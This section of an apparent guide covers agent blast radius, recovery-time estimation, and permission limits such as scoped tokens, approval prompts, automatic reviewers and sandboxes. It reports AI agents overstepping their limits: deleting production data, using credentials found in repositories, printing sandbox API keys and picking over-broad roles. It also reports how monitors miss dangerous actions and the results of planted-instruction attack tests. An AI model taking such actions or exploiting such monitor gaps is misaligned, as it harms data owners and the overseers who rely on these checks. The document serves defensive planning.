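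Some paths in a wide blast radius are more urgent than others. Microsoft's Defender security product draws a graph from a chosen account or machine to the organisation's most critical assets. It first displays the eight highest-rated paths and keeps the full list in a side panel. It stops after five hops in a cloud environment and never goes beyond seven. Microsoft warns that the graph is an approximation and that an attacker may not take every path on it. A limit keeps the graph readable, but a team should be wary of assuming that long paths don't matter, because the older tools in the TAC comparison failed on paths of five steps or more.

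In an exercise, participants can rank each resource by how many steps an agent needs to reach it, how many minutes would pass before someone noticed its loss, and whether a usable copy would survive.

The number of steps an agent would need to reach something helps in deciding what to check first, but it is a poor reason for leaving that thing out. Unplanned steps are unlikely to be independent. An agent that has just solved a problem by finding one token may well look for another, and an extra step takes it only a few seconds. If each of two steps had a 5% chance and they were independent, the chance of both would be 0.25%, but the real chance would probably be higher.

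Resources that are the same number of steps away can differ in how long their loss would take to detect. The production database and its snapshots are both three steps away, but customers would report a missing database within minutes, while missing snapshots could go unnoticed until someone needed one. The snapshots therefore need an alert more urgently, even though losing them alone scores lower for harm.

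Participants should usually give the most weight to whether the company could still recover. Suppose two companies each have an agent that can delete every live system, but only the second company's agent can also delete the last backup. The first company would face some very bad days, while the second may have no data to restore, yet participants might describe both blast radii as "everything". Any path that reaches both a system and its last usable copy belongs at the top of the list, however many steps it takes.

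## How long recovery takes and how to test the estimate

A company that still has a usable copy of its data also needs to know how long it would be without the service. Recovery time runs from the agent's destructive action, even if nobody notices it for a day, until the service works again and someone has confirmed that the restored records are correct. PocketOS was running on an old copy well before it got its full data back, so a team has to agree on the end point before it compares figures.

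### Recovery time and the targets around it

Recovery time is how long a system took to recover from an incident. Managers also set recovery targets in advance, and NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* defines three terms for them. The last column of the table gives invented values for a car rental company's booking system.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
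| Maximum tolerable downtime | The total time the owner is willing to have a business process out of action | 8 hours |
| Recovery time objective (RTO) | The longest a system can be unavailable before the effect on other systems and on the business process becomes unacceptable | 5 hours |
| Recovery point objective (RPO) | The point before the disruption to which the company can recover its data, which determines how much recent data it loses | 1 hour earlier |

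The recovery time objective normally has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, because staff may need to reprocess data after the system returns. In the example, they need three hours to re-enter bookings, so the system has to be back within five. The recovery point objective is separate from both. A company that backs up once a night can lose almost a day of bookings however fast it restores the backup, so it cannot meet a one-hour recovery point objective.

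Mean time to recovery is the average recovery time over a set of past incidents. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report by Davidovič, uses simulations to show that this average is a poor basis for decisions or for spotting trends. The main problem is that a few very long incidents dominate it. *Measuring Incident Duration*, which builds on the Google report, uses the example of one company from that report, where half of the incidents lasted less than 67 minutes but 5% lasted more than 528. It models the durations with a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The mean of that distribution is about 153 minutes, longer than nearly three-quarters of the incidents.

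The exact shape of the distribution is in dispute, since a 2022 report from the VOID, a public collection of software incident reports, found that the lognormal curve fits some organisations but not others. The skew is much less doubtful. InfoQ reports that companies in an earlier VOID report resolved 53% of incidents within two hours, while the rest took longer, some of them much longer. Bug fixing has an even longer tail. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (2026) found that the mean resolution time for 1,672 Apache issues was 10.7 times the median. However, a bug can wait for months because nobody has chosen to work on it, which is rarely true of an outage.

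A company also can't use its average recovery time to find out whether its exercises are working. *Measuring Incident Duration* ran simulations that each compared 100 incidents before an improvement with 100 after it. Even with a measure better suited to skewed data, a real 10% improvement was statistically detectable in only about 8% of the simulations. Most of the incidents behind a typical average are also probably ordinary faults that a restart or a reversed release can fix, so they are little help in estimating how long it would take to restore a deleted database.

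### The stages of a recovery

An estimate is easier to check if the team divides it into stages.

| Stage | It is finished when | What often delays it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Someone knows that data is missing | Monitoring treats a valid deletion as normal |
| Stop the agent | The agent has stopped and its tokens no longer work | Nobody on call can revoke the token, or a live service also depends on it |
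| Find what was lost | The team has a list of affected systems, with times | The agent's account is wrong, or only the provider has the log |
| Reach a usable copy | Someone with access has found a copy from before the damage | The copy is in another account, or the provider has to release it |
| Restore | The data is on a working server | Slow disks or a slow network |
| Verify | Staff have checked the data and the application | Nobody has decided what to check |
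| Re-enter missing records | Records created since the copy are back | The information is scattered across payments, emails and calendars |

Teams are most likely to forget the last two stages. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026), a model of outages for insurers, treats a provider's outage and the customer's further recovery as separate periods because the customer may still have to restore data, restart applications and check that everything is consistent after the provider's service returns. Re-entering records can also continue for weeks while the service is running, so the team should give one figure for "working with checked data" and another for "complete".

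Some stages can overlap. If one engineer revokes tokens while another looks for backups, recovery takes as long as the slowest chain of dependent steps. But if the same engineer has to do both, the times add up.

#### Arithmetic for the restore stage

The restore stage is the only one with a simple formula:

restore time = amount of data / transfer speed

At 100 megabytes per second, restoring 600 gigabytes takes 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes. The estimate has to use the speed of the slowest part of the route, which may be a disk, the network or the database as it loads the records. Network speeds are usually given in megabits, so they have to be converted to megabytes. A link of 100 megabits per second carries only 12.5 megabytes per second, and the same restoration would take more than 13 hours.

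Participants may settle on 100 minutes as the recovery time because it is the only figure they can calculate. At PocketOS, the restoration took only 30 minutes of the two days. Two older incidents, both caused by people, show how much that share can vary.

### GitLab, 2017

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how engineers at the code-hosting company were trying to repair a secondary database server that had fallen behind the primary. The repair required an empty data directory on the secondary. At about 23:30 UTC, an engineer deleted the directory on the primary by mistake. The engineer stopped the command a second or two after noticing, but about 300 GB had already been deleted.

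The team therefore knew almost at once what had happened, and needed no time to stop an agent or reconstruct its actions. It had four ways of copying data, and most of them failed:

- The daily database backup had been stopping with an error, because the backup program was from an older version than the database. The storage folder was empty.
- The program sent error messages by email, but the receiving server rejected them.
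- GitLab had not switched on its cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers, because it assumed the other backups were enough.
- The secondary server was no use either, because an engineer had already wiped it as part of the repair.

GitLab was left with the snapshots it took to load production data into staging. The regular one was almost 24 hours old. By luck, an engineer had taken another about six hours before the deletion, to test something unrelated. GitLab used that one and lost the database changes made since, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

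Copying the data back took around 18 hours, almost the whole outage, because staging's cheap disks were limited to about 60 megabits (7.5 megabytes) per second. At that speed, the 600 GB in the earlier example would take more than 22 hours. So the restore stage can be the longest after all if the only good copy is somewhere nobody expected to restore from.

A tabletop discussion held a week before the GitLab incident would probably have missed the problem, because someone would have said that the company had daily backups and nobody in the room would have known otherwise. Opening the storage folder would have taken a minute and shown that the backups were missing. GitLab attributed the failure to the fact that nobody was responsible for testing the backups.

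### Atlassian, 2022

At Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, a script meant to remove an old app deleted 883 customer sites in 23 minutes, according to the company's own review (Atlassian, 2022). The team that requested the deletion had supplied identifiers for whole sites instead of for the app, and the deletion service accepted either kind without a warning. Reviewers had checked how the script called the service, but not the identifiers.

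A customer complained to Atlassian eight minutes after the script started, while it was still deleting sites. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the script used a standard deletion process. Atlassian connected the complaint with the script 75 minutes after the first deletion. The deletion happened on 5 April, and Atlassian finished restoring the sites 13 days later, on 18 April.

Unlike GitLab, Atlassian had good backups that it tested continuously. It could restore a single database or a single customer's site, but it had never restored hundreds of sites into systems that other customers were using. Its first method took about 70 steps and 48 hours for each batch, and would have taken three weeks in total. Engineers then found a way to reuse the old site identifiers, which removed more than half the steps and cut the time to about 12 hours. They restored 771 of the 883 sites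 this way.

As the engineers restored sites faster, checking the restored sites became a bottleneck, and Atlassian assigned more than 450 support engineers to that work. The script had also deleted the contact details of many customers, who couldn't file an ordinary support request without a valid site address. An agent that deletes a customer database could easily cause the same problem, so a team should keep a copy of its contact list elsewhere.

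Atlassian missed its recovery time objective but met its recovery point objective of one hour, since it could restore the data to five minutes before the deletion. It reports that switching to a standby data centre, which it tests regularly, typically takes 60 to 120 seconds. Switching is much simpler than rebuilding hundreds of sites, so rehearsal explains only part of the difference in recovery time. Still, testing recovery from one kind of failure may be irrelevant to another.

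### Why likely values add up to too little

Suppose recovery has five stages in sequence, and participants estimate that each will take 10 minutes at best, 20 minutes most likely and 90 minutes at worst. Adding the most likely times gives 100 minutes, which is far too low an estimate of the average total, because each stage can finish at most 10 minutes earlier than its most likely time but up to 70 minutes later.

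A triangular distribution is a simple way to account for this. It rises in a straight line from the lowest value to the likely one, then falls in a straight line to the highest. Its mean is:

mean = (low + likely + high) / 3

For each stage, this gives (10 + 20 + 90) / 3 = 40 minutes, so the five stages take 200 minutes on average, twice the first answer. Each stage has a one in eight chance of finishing within its "likely" 20 minutes. If the stages are independent, the chance that all five take 100 minutes or less in total is below 1%.

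A manager will usually want a time the team can expect to meet. If the length of each stage is independent of the others, nine in ten recoveries would finish within about 250 minutes. But delays often have a common cause, such as one tired engineer handling an incident at three in the morning. If all the stages are fast or slow together, the mean is still 200 minutes, but the time within which nine in ten recoveries finish rises to about 330 minutes.

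Even these figures may be too low, because people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. In a 1994 experiment by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, students predicted on average that they would finish a thesis in about 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible. They took about 56. This suggests that a participant's "worst case" can also be too optimistic, although restoring a database is not much like writing a thesis. The triangular distribution makes the problem worse because it assigns zero probability to any time above the highest estimate. GitLab's engineers, for example, are unlikely to have given 18 hours as the upper limit for a copy they had never planned to use.

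### A copy that the same event can destroy

These estimates assume that a backup survives the incident. A failure domain is a set of things that a single event can destroy. If the agent's token can delete both the database and its backups, they are in the same failure domain. If the agent deletes both, the restore time can't be estimated because there is nothing to restore. Jarmak points out that an architecture diagram may show the two far apart even though one credential gives access to both.

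Participants should estimate recovery time separately for the case where the backup survives and the case where it doesn't. Suppose restoring from the backup takes 4 hours, rebuilding the records by hand takes 200 hours, and the chance of losing the backup is 10%. The average is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 200 = 23.6 hours, but neither recovery would take close to 23.6 hours. "Four hours, or more than a week" is a much more useful answer, and it shows that protecting the backup would help more than speeding up the restoration.

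Jarmak adds that no credential available to the agent should be able to shorten the period for which the company keeps an independent backup. If an agent changes the retention period from 30 days to one, the storage system will soon delete the older copies, even though the agent has deleted nothing itself. The agent may still need to know whether last night's backup succeeded, which it can check on a read-only status page. A separate group of administrators should hold the right to change backup policy, and the agent should not be able to request that right through its usual route for extra rights.

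A live replica, which copies each change from the main database as it happens, doesn't count as independent. It protects against a broken server, but it will normally copy deletions too.

### Undoing an agent's actions

The quickest recovery would be an undo command, and researchers have proposed several. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back, and even fewer could reverse effects on outside systems.

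The checkpoints in coding assistants don't cover outside services, so restoring one can cause new harm. In an example from *ACRFence* (2026), an agent pays Bob $500 and then crashes. Restoring the checkpoint removes the payment from the agent's history but not the bank's, so the agent pays again under a new reference number, and the bank accepts it as a new transaction.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to restore an agent's sandbox and the remote services it changed together. The system takes snapshots of the sandbox's files and running programs. For remote services, it records a compensating action, an operation that reverses an earlier change. For example, it saves the original values of database rows before the agent alters them. In tests on system and database administration, this added only 1% to 3% to task time.

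The method works only for requests that pass through Planarian and have a usable reverse operation. A command sent straight to a hosting company with a token the agent found, as at PocketOS, would probably bypass Planarian. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares Planarian with similar systems, including *AgentRewind* (2026), which restores an agent's context and environment together. The paper concludes that none of them removes the need to check what outside services have already done.

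*POLAR* (2026) derives a recovery sequence before anyone approves the action. This seems especially useful for a tabletop exercise, because participants can also ask, before the agent runs a command, exactly how they would reverse it.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give a good test for the answers. They call a recovery "exact restoration" only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the person or program responsible can write it back without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Recovering the PocketOS data from Railway's hidden copy would fail this test because the customer needed Railway to restore it.

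Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes. Of the 203 tools outside the safest class, they labelled 31 as exactly restorable and put 115 in the least recoverable class. These labels are drafts, and many may well be wrong. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals. Most of the others were stricter. The review covered all 31 "restorable" tools, but only two tools in total received that rating. It is therefore risky to rely on a tool's description to decide whether a team could undo the tool's actions.

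Their experiments also show that undoing an agent's change can erase other people's work. In one, an agent edited a file and someone else then made a legitimate change. Restoring the earlier snapshot brought back the original text but erased that person's change. A merge that compared the versions kept both changes when they were in different paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. Removing a database table that an agent had created also erased a row someone had added later. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check against that state would have passed.

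A team should usually restore a backup to a new server and compare it with what is left of the live system, because restoring it over the live database could destroy every order that arrived after the backup.

### Measuring recovery with drills and injected faults

A restore drill replaces the team's guesses about the later stages with measurements. Jarmak describes recovery as "a measured property" and treats an architecture diagram as only a hypothesis about it. Her protocol is for software that runs agents, but most of it carries over to a company's databases:

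1. Write down the claim first. An example is "Using only the independent backup, the engineer on call can restore the orders database to a new server within four hours, with no more than one hour of orders missing".
2. Choose the events that start and stop the clock. Stopping it when the copy finishes would leave out verification.
3. Cut the restored copy off from the outside world, so that it can't email customers or charge their cards. GitLab removed webhooks, which send automatic messages to other systems, from its staging data for this reason. It then had to recover them separately when staging became its only good source.
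4. Give the engineer only the information and access that would be available in a real incident. If the organiser supplies a missing password, the drill no longer measures the company's own ability to recover.
5. Time each stage separately, and compare the result with something reliable, such as a count of orders from the payment processor.
6. Record the amount of data, the software versions and who took part. The result may no longer hold after any of these changes.

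A restore drill starts after the deletion, so it can't measure how long the team takes to notice one. To measure that, someone has to cause a failure on purpose, which is called fault injection. A cautious way to do this is to create a disposable database with the same alerts as the real one, delete it with the agent's ordinary identity, and record when the engineer on call finds out. If the system refuses the deletion, the team learns that the agent's identity can't delete that database, which is an even better result.

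One successful recovery test is weak evidence. Jarmak cites experiments on three data-processing systems in which the effect of a failure changed as failures were repeated, so a test that stopped after the first restart would have missed the change. In one of Jarmak's own tests, an agent system passed all 13 checks after a forced crash, but Jarmak limits the claim to that crash and configuration.

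A little probability shows how slowly confidence grows. If a company runs *n* drills under the same conditions, the chance that the next recovery takes longer than any so far is:

1 / (n + 1)

If a real incident were no harder than the drills, the chance that recovery would take longer than in the slowest drill would be 50% after one drill and 20% after four. A real incident is likely to be harder because nobody has scheduled it, so the true chance is probably higher.

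Drills should also include the clean-up. Jarmak cites research on cloud incidents in which the recovery attempt, not the original fault, caused the severe failure. A script meant to remove duplicate records after a restoration can delete genuine ones, and people run it in a hurry.

### What a discussion can estimate

Drills take time and money, so a team can't run one for every system and scenario. A tabletop exercise can cover part of the estimate without a drill and help the team decide which drills are worth running.

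Participants in a tabletop exercise can work out which recovery steps have to wait for others. They can find out, for example, that only one engineer can open the backup account and that she is on holiday next week. They can also look up the backup schedule, the retention period and whether the hosting contract guarantees a response time. An exercise may be better than a drill for this, because a drill usually follows one recovery route, while participants in an exercise can discuss what would happen if that route were unavailable.

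They are much worse at estimating transfer speeds, how long checks take and how quickly a provider will respond. Experience helps only if it is with the same task, as Atlassian found when it had to restore hundreds of sites instead of one.

The team can choose its first drill by finding the stage of recovery whose uncertain duration could change a decision. Suppose the booking company estimates 5 to 20 minutes to notice a deletion, 10 to 60 minutes to reach the backup, 1 to 10 hours to restore it and 30 to 90 minutes to verify it. The total ranges from under two hours to almost 13, while the recovery time objective is five hours. Measuring the first stage more precisely would barely narrow that range. One timed restoration could show whether the company can meet its objective or needs faster storage, a smaller database or a more realistic objective.

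## Permissions, approvals and instructions as limits on an agent

Once a team has estimated what an agent could damage and how long recovery would take, it must decide how to limit the agent. It can write a rule in the prompt, ask a person to approve each action, have a second model review the action, or give the agent a credential that doesn't permit the harmful action. These limits differ mainly in what enforces them, and tests suggest that some fail often.

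### Least privilege and permission scope

By the 1970s, computer scientists had a principle for this decision, called least privilege. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credited David J. Edwards of the NSA with the idea that every program should have only the privilege it needs to do its job. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, applied it to users as well, and defined it as using "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (quoted in Shostack + Friends, *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege*, 2005). Its main purpose was to limit the damage from an accident or error, and most of the agent incidents described earlier were accidents.

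Saltzer and Schroeder also define a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading rather than writing. A permission's scope is the actions, resources and environments it covers, and the period for which it is valid. For an agent, it helps to check seven dimensions separately.

| Dimension | What the team decides | A narrow setting |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who holds the permission | An account that only this agent uses |
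| Action | What the holder may do | Read and add rows, but not delete them |
| Resource | What the holder may act on | One database |
| Environment | Where the permission works | Staging only |
| Duration | How long it lasts | One hour |
| Network | Which addresses the holder can contact | The staging database and the package registry |
| Rate | How much the holder may do in a given time | Ten deletions a minute |

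A token can be narrow in most of these dimensions and still be dangerous because of one. For example, a token that works for only an hour and from one machine can still delete a production database if its permissions allow it.

A rate limit helps when the damage consists of many small actions, but not when a single command can remove a whole disk volume. At ten deletions a minute, an agent would take 80 hours to delete 48,000 files, which gives someone time to notice.

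### Tokens for three common tasks

The tokens below are invented examples, and some providers may not offer limits this precise.

| Task | Good token | Bad token |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug | Belongs to the agent. Reads one repository, pushes only to branches whose names start with "agent/" and opens pull requests. Expires after two hours. | The developer's personal token, which can change or delete every repository the developer owns. Never expires. |
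| Run a migration in staging | Changes tables in one staging database and has no rights over backups. Expires after one hour. | A token labelled "staging" that covers the whole cloud account, including production and its snapshots. |
| Investigate a production fault | Reads one service's logs and a copy of its data without customer details. Allows ten queries a minute and expires after four hours. | The on-call engineer's administrator role, which can also change and delete the service. |

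Even with a least-privilege migration token, an agent can drop every table in the staging database, because a migration may need to drop tables. The team therefore still needs a script that refills staging. The bug-fix token gives the agent more access than it appears to if the pipeline runs unreviewed branches with the pipeline's own credentials.

The production token is probably the most likely to gain permissions over time. In July guidance on least privilege for agents, Microsoft (2026) describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the job seems to involve only reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants broader access than it intended instead of redesigning the role. A better approach would be to leave the investigation token unchanged and issue a second one for a specific repair after someone has read the diagnosis.

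### What enforces each limit

| Limit | What has to work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | The model follows the rule | The model misreads it or gives another instruction more weight |
| Approval prompt | A person reads and understands the command | The person approves out of habit, or shares the agent's mistake |
| Automatic reviewer | A classifier judges the action correctly | It misjudges the danger or what the user agreed to |
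| Scoped token | The service checks the token's rights | Someone granted too many rights, or the agent also holds a wider token |
| Sandbox | The operating system blocks the access | The settings allow too much, or the sandbox contains a powerful credential |

The first and third limits depend on a model, whose behaviour is probabilistic. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a monitor that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time. If 100 dangerous requests reached it and its errors were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). By contrast, a database that checks tokens should refuse every delete request made with a token that has no right to delete.

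The last two limits can fail too, but usually because of a setting that someone can inspect and test before an incident, whereas nobody can check in the same way how attentive a developer will be at the end of the work week.

### How well written rules work

Telling an agent what the user has authorised can make it much less likely to overstep. *Overeager Coding Agents* compared runs of the same tasks with and without a passage stating what the user had authorised. Claude Code overstepped in none of the runs with the passage and in 17.1% of those without it. Removing the passage also raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points for every model the researchers compared across harnesses.

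The researchers treat this partly as a problem with test design, because an agent doesn't have to infer boundaries that the prompt states. Stating them is an easy improvement for a team to make. But the person writing a real prompt has to think of the danger first, and few people asking for a correction to a help page would think to mention the production database.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared a written rule with an enforced one. The written rule was a 278-word file of standing instructions kept in the repository. The enforced rule was a gate that used no model and blocked forbidden requests to a simulated service. Three agents worked on tasks that offered a temptation, such as a destructive shortcut.

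With the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in five of 90 steps, three times without the rules file and twice with it. The gate blocked all five attempts. Forbidden requests reached the service in seven of the 45 comparison runs, which had no gate and replaced the rules file with an unrelated file of the same length.

These numbers are too small to show whether the rules file reduced the attempts. Because of an error in the run script, Dhuri also never tested the rules file without the gate at the boundaries involving the service. The file may still have helped. In all five runs of one task type without it, the agent OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository. With the file, no found token reached the service, but the agent tried once with an administrator's token and the gate stopped it, so the gate was still needed.

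Many teams seem to rely on written instructions alone. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files from public repositories and found that fewer than 1% declared permission boundaries, compared with 33% of the files that configure GitHub's build pipelines. Madatha calls this result only indicative because the search program was fragile and found just 31 genuine declarations. Some teams may also set permissions elsewhere, such as in the cloud account. A firmer finding is that about 10% of the files were exact copies of files in unrelated repositories, so some teams may be using rules written for a different system.

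### How well people and automatic reviewers catch dangerous commands

An approval prompt requires a person to confirm one action before it runs. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar idea called a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before getting access. Its purpose is to create an opportunity for human judgement. An approval prompt also creates this opportunity, but people may not use it.

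Most of the available figures come from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code and ran or commissioned the tests described here. It published the largest test in August 2026 to explain why it was making automatic review the default, so it had an interest in a result that favoured the automatic reviewer, the classifier that allows or blocks actions in Claude Code's auto mode.

#### The approval study

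Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect, because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same set (89%). The published totals imply the following breakdown.

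| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed, a lower share than they caught overall. Commands that one check misses may well be harder for the other to catch, so a team can't assume that a person will make up for a classifier's mistakes.

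The testers also got worse as the prompts accumulated, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed the same.

Developers might be more careful with their own systems than testers were with an artificial one, so the 13.6% may be too low for real work. But developers have their own reasons to hurry, and no published figure settles the question.

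#### Evidence from real use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is more telling. Perhaps people read plans because they are rarer and describe a whole piece of work, but plans may also give them more to disagree with. About a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

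Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained production-level harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The lower rate in auto mode may not be due to the reviewer, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The results are also limited because a model graded the harm and the sample included only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data.

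#### The reviewer's errors

In an earlier test, published in March 2026, Anthropic ran the reviewer on 52 real overeager actions and 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees. The reviewer missed 17% of the overeager actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls. Because the test included only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

The reviewer works in two stages. The fast first stage missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. The second stage rechecks whatever the first has flagged. It cut the wrong blocks to about 0.4% of ordinary calls, but allowed some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

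Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 ordinary calls and ten dangerous ones in a month. At the March rates, the reviewer would stop about eight of the dangerous calls and let two through. It would also block 40 harmless calls, so five out of six blocks would be false alarms. Staff who see mostly false alarms may start overriding them, and then whether a dangerous call stays blocked depends on human attention again.

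Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 planted-instruction scenarios, ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, whereas 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in the equivalent mode of OpenAI's Codex. However, only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models without the reviewer, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The test provides little evidence about overeager actions or honest mistakes, which involve no attacker.

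#### When to ask a person

According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings file can't switch a session into auto mode or the mode that skips approval prompts, so a downloaded repository can't loosen these limits by itself. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Those reviews differ from the situation in the study where people missed more than 86% of dangerous commands. A developer who sees one deletion request a week, with the name of the database and the age of its newest backup, is much more likely to notice a problem than one who has already clicked through 50 prompts. Teams should therefore save approvals for a few serious actions and use other limits for the rest.

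Even then, the person has to know the facts, as Grigorev at DataTalks.Club did not.

### Setting limits outside the model

In the staging migration, for example, the team can build its limits in order, starting with the agent's account and ending with the machine it runs on.

The agent needs its own account. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity that receives permissions a principal and describe it as the unit of accountability. If the agent borrows a developer's account, the database log will show the developer's name beside every deletion the agent makes, and revoking access will lock the developer out during the incident. Microsoft recommends giving each agent identity a named owner and a stated purpose, and warns that sharing a secret among several agents makes revocation slow and incomplete. Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry service creates an identity for the agent, lets administrators assign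 roles to it, and issues a scoped token when the agent calls a tool, so nobody has to put a password in the prompt or the code.

**Short-lived tokens.** An agent's account can last for years, but its permission to change the staging database for a migration should last only as long as that migration. A team that runs two one-hour migrations a week needs 104 hours of access a year. A permanent token is valid for 8,760 hours a year, so short-lived tokens remove almost 99% of the time in which a forgotten copy would work. They do little about mistakes made during a migration. The system must also enforce the expiry, because a token that someone only promised to revoke may still work a year later.

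An agent's rights to read and to delete data should be separate. Before a migration, the agent can inspect the database with a read-only role. It then receives a second role that can change tables, and returns to the first when it has finished. Neither role should include the right to grant further rights. In an incident at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. The automatic reviewer caught the mistake, but an agent without the right to assign that role could not have made it.

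**Deletion protection.** Many cloud services have a setting that blocks deletion of a resource until someone switches the setting off. The agent must not have permission to do so. For databases, the setting usually protects the database as a whole but not the rows inside it. It would probably have stopped the deletion of the database at DataTalks.Club, but not the command that emptied the Supabase tables.

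**Delayed deletion.** If every other limit fails, soft deletion lets the team recover, provided the delay is long enough for someone to notice the loss. A 48-hour delay is ample for a database that customers use every hour, but too short for an archive that someone opens once a quarter. Only an account other than the agent's should be able to end the delay early. Otherwise, the agent could permanently delete an item by deleting it and then ending the delay.

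The agent's commands should run in a sandbox, where the operating system limits access to both files and network connections. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, describe how Anthropic combines the two, using file limits to protect sensitive system files and network limits to stop sensitive data from leaving. They also note that OpenAI's Codex agents run with network access off by default and can edit files only in the active workspace. For the migration, the team would allow connections to the staging database and little else. A similar network rule at PocketOS would have kept the agent from contacting Railway, even though it had the token.

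People who build sandboxes can easily leave credentials in them. In Dhuri's experiment, each agent ran in a container that could reach only its model provider and the simulated service. The container also held API keys for four companies, which Dhuri had left there by accident. In one run the agent listed its environment and printed all four keys, although no agent used another company's key. Teams should check a sandbox for credentials before relying on it to contain an agent.

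If a provider offers only wide tokens, the team can put a gate like Dhuri's in front of the service. The gate holds the wide token and forwards only permitted requests, while the agent holds no token. The gate takes some work to build and then needs protection itself.

Finally, the team should practise withdrawing the agent's access. Microsoft recommends rehearsing how to disable the agent's identity, replace its credentials and reverse common mistakes. The off switch should work without the agent's cooperation. Bengio and colleagues cite advice from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority to run such switches on a separate system the agent can't alter.

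### Where official guidance agrees and differs

Three recent documents give detailed advice on agent permissions. In May, CISA announced the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from several cyber agencies. Microsoft's guidance and the Singapore Consensus, which has a companion report on managing risks from agents, followed in July.

All three recommend least privilege, a distinct identity for each agent and human approval for some serious actions, and they prefer access that expires. They differ on how widely organisations should use agents and on what should happen as an agent proves reliable.

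| Question | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Microsoft | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are suitable? | Only low-risk, non-sensitive ones | No general ban on sensitive tasks | Depends on context, risk and the controls in place |
| What do permissions attach to? | A distinct agent identity, with credentials that expire after the job | A stable identity with temporary roles | The current task, more than a lasting identity |
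| When does a person approve? | Before high-impact actions, such as deleting critical records | Before deletion, export or changes to privileges | According to risk and reversibility, with less approval as reliability grows |

Taken literally, the agencies' advice would rule out using an agent to investigate a fault in a sensitive production system, even with the good token described above. But the agencies also explain how to control resets and deletions of critical records, so they apparently expect some organisations to go beyond that advice. Microsoft sells identity and security products for agents, so it has a commercial reason to explain how to use agents safely rather than how to avoid them. In August, Microsoft (2026) added recommendations on containing agents, which focus on actions that agents take without a user's explicit approval.

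The positions on identity are partly compatible, because a team can keep one named account for the agent, as Microsoft suggests, and change its permissions for each task. This is harder when an agent creates short-lived helper agents. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who argue that lasting credentials are impractical for these helpers and that they need temporary ones.

The agencies want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. Bengio and colleagues agree that people need fixed points at which to intervene, but argue that they can't approve every step of a long task. They also report that both Anthropic and Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a weakness. They propose relaxing the requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. This is reasonable for frequent, reversible work but much riskier for a rare deletion, because 500 successful bug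 fixes are little evidence of how the agent will behave when it finds a production token.

The sources also disagree about using AI to check AI. The agencies suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy, and requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes. Madatha argues that one unpredictable component can't be a trustworthy control for another. The approval study suggests that this is too strict, since the automatic reviewer caught far more dangerous actions than the testers did. But a reviewer that misses one in six of them, or even one in nine, shouldn't be the only protection for the last backup.

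According to Bengio and colleagues, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology advises organisations not to let agents use administrator privileges. Singapore's IMDA lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set. Bengio and colleagues describe least privilege as a baseline requirement in these frameworks but not yet an enforceable regulation.

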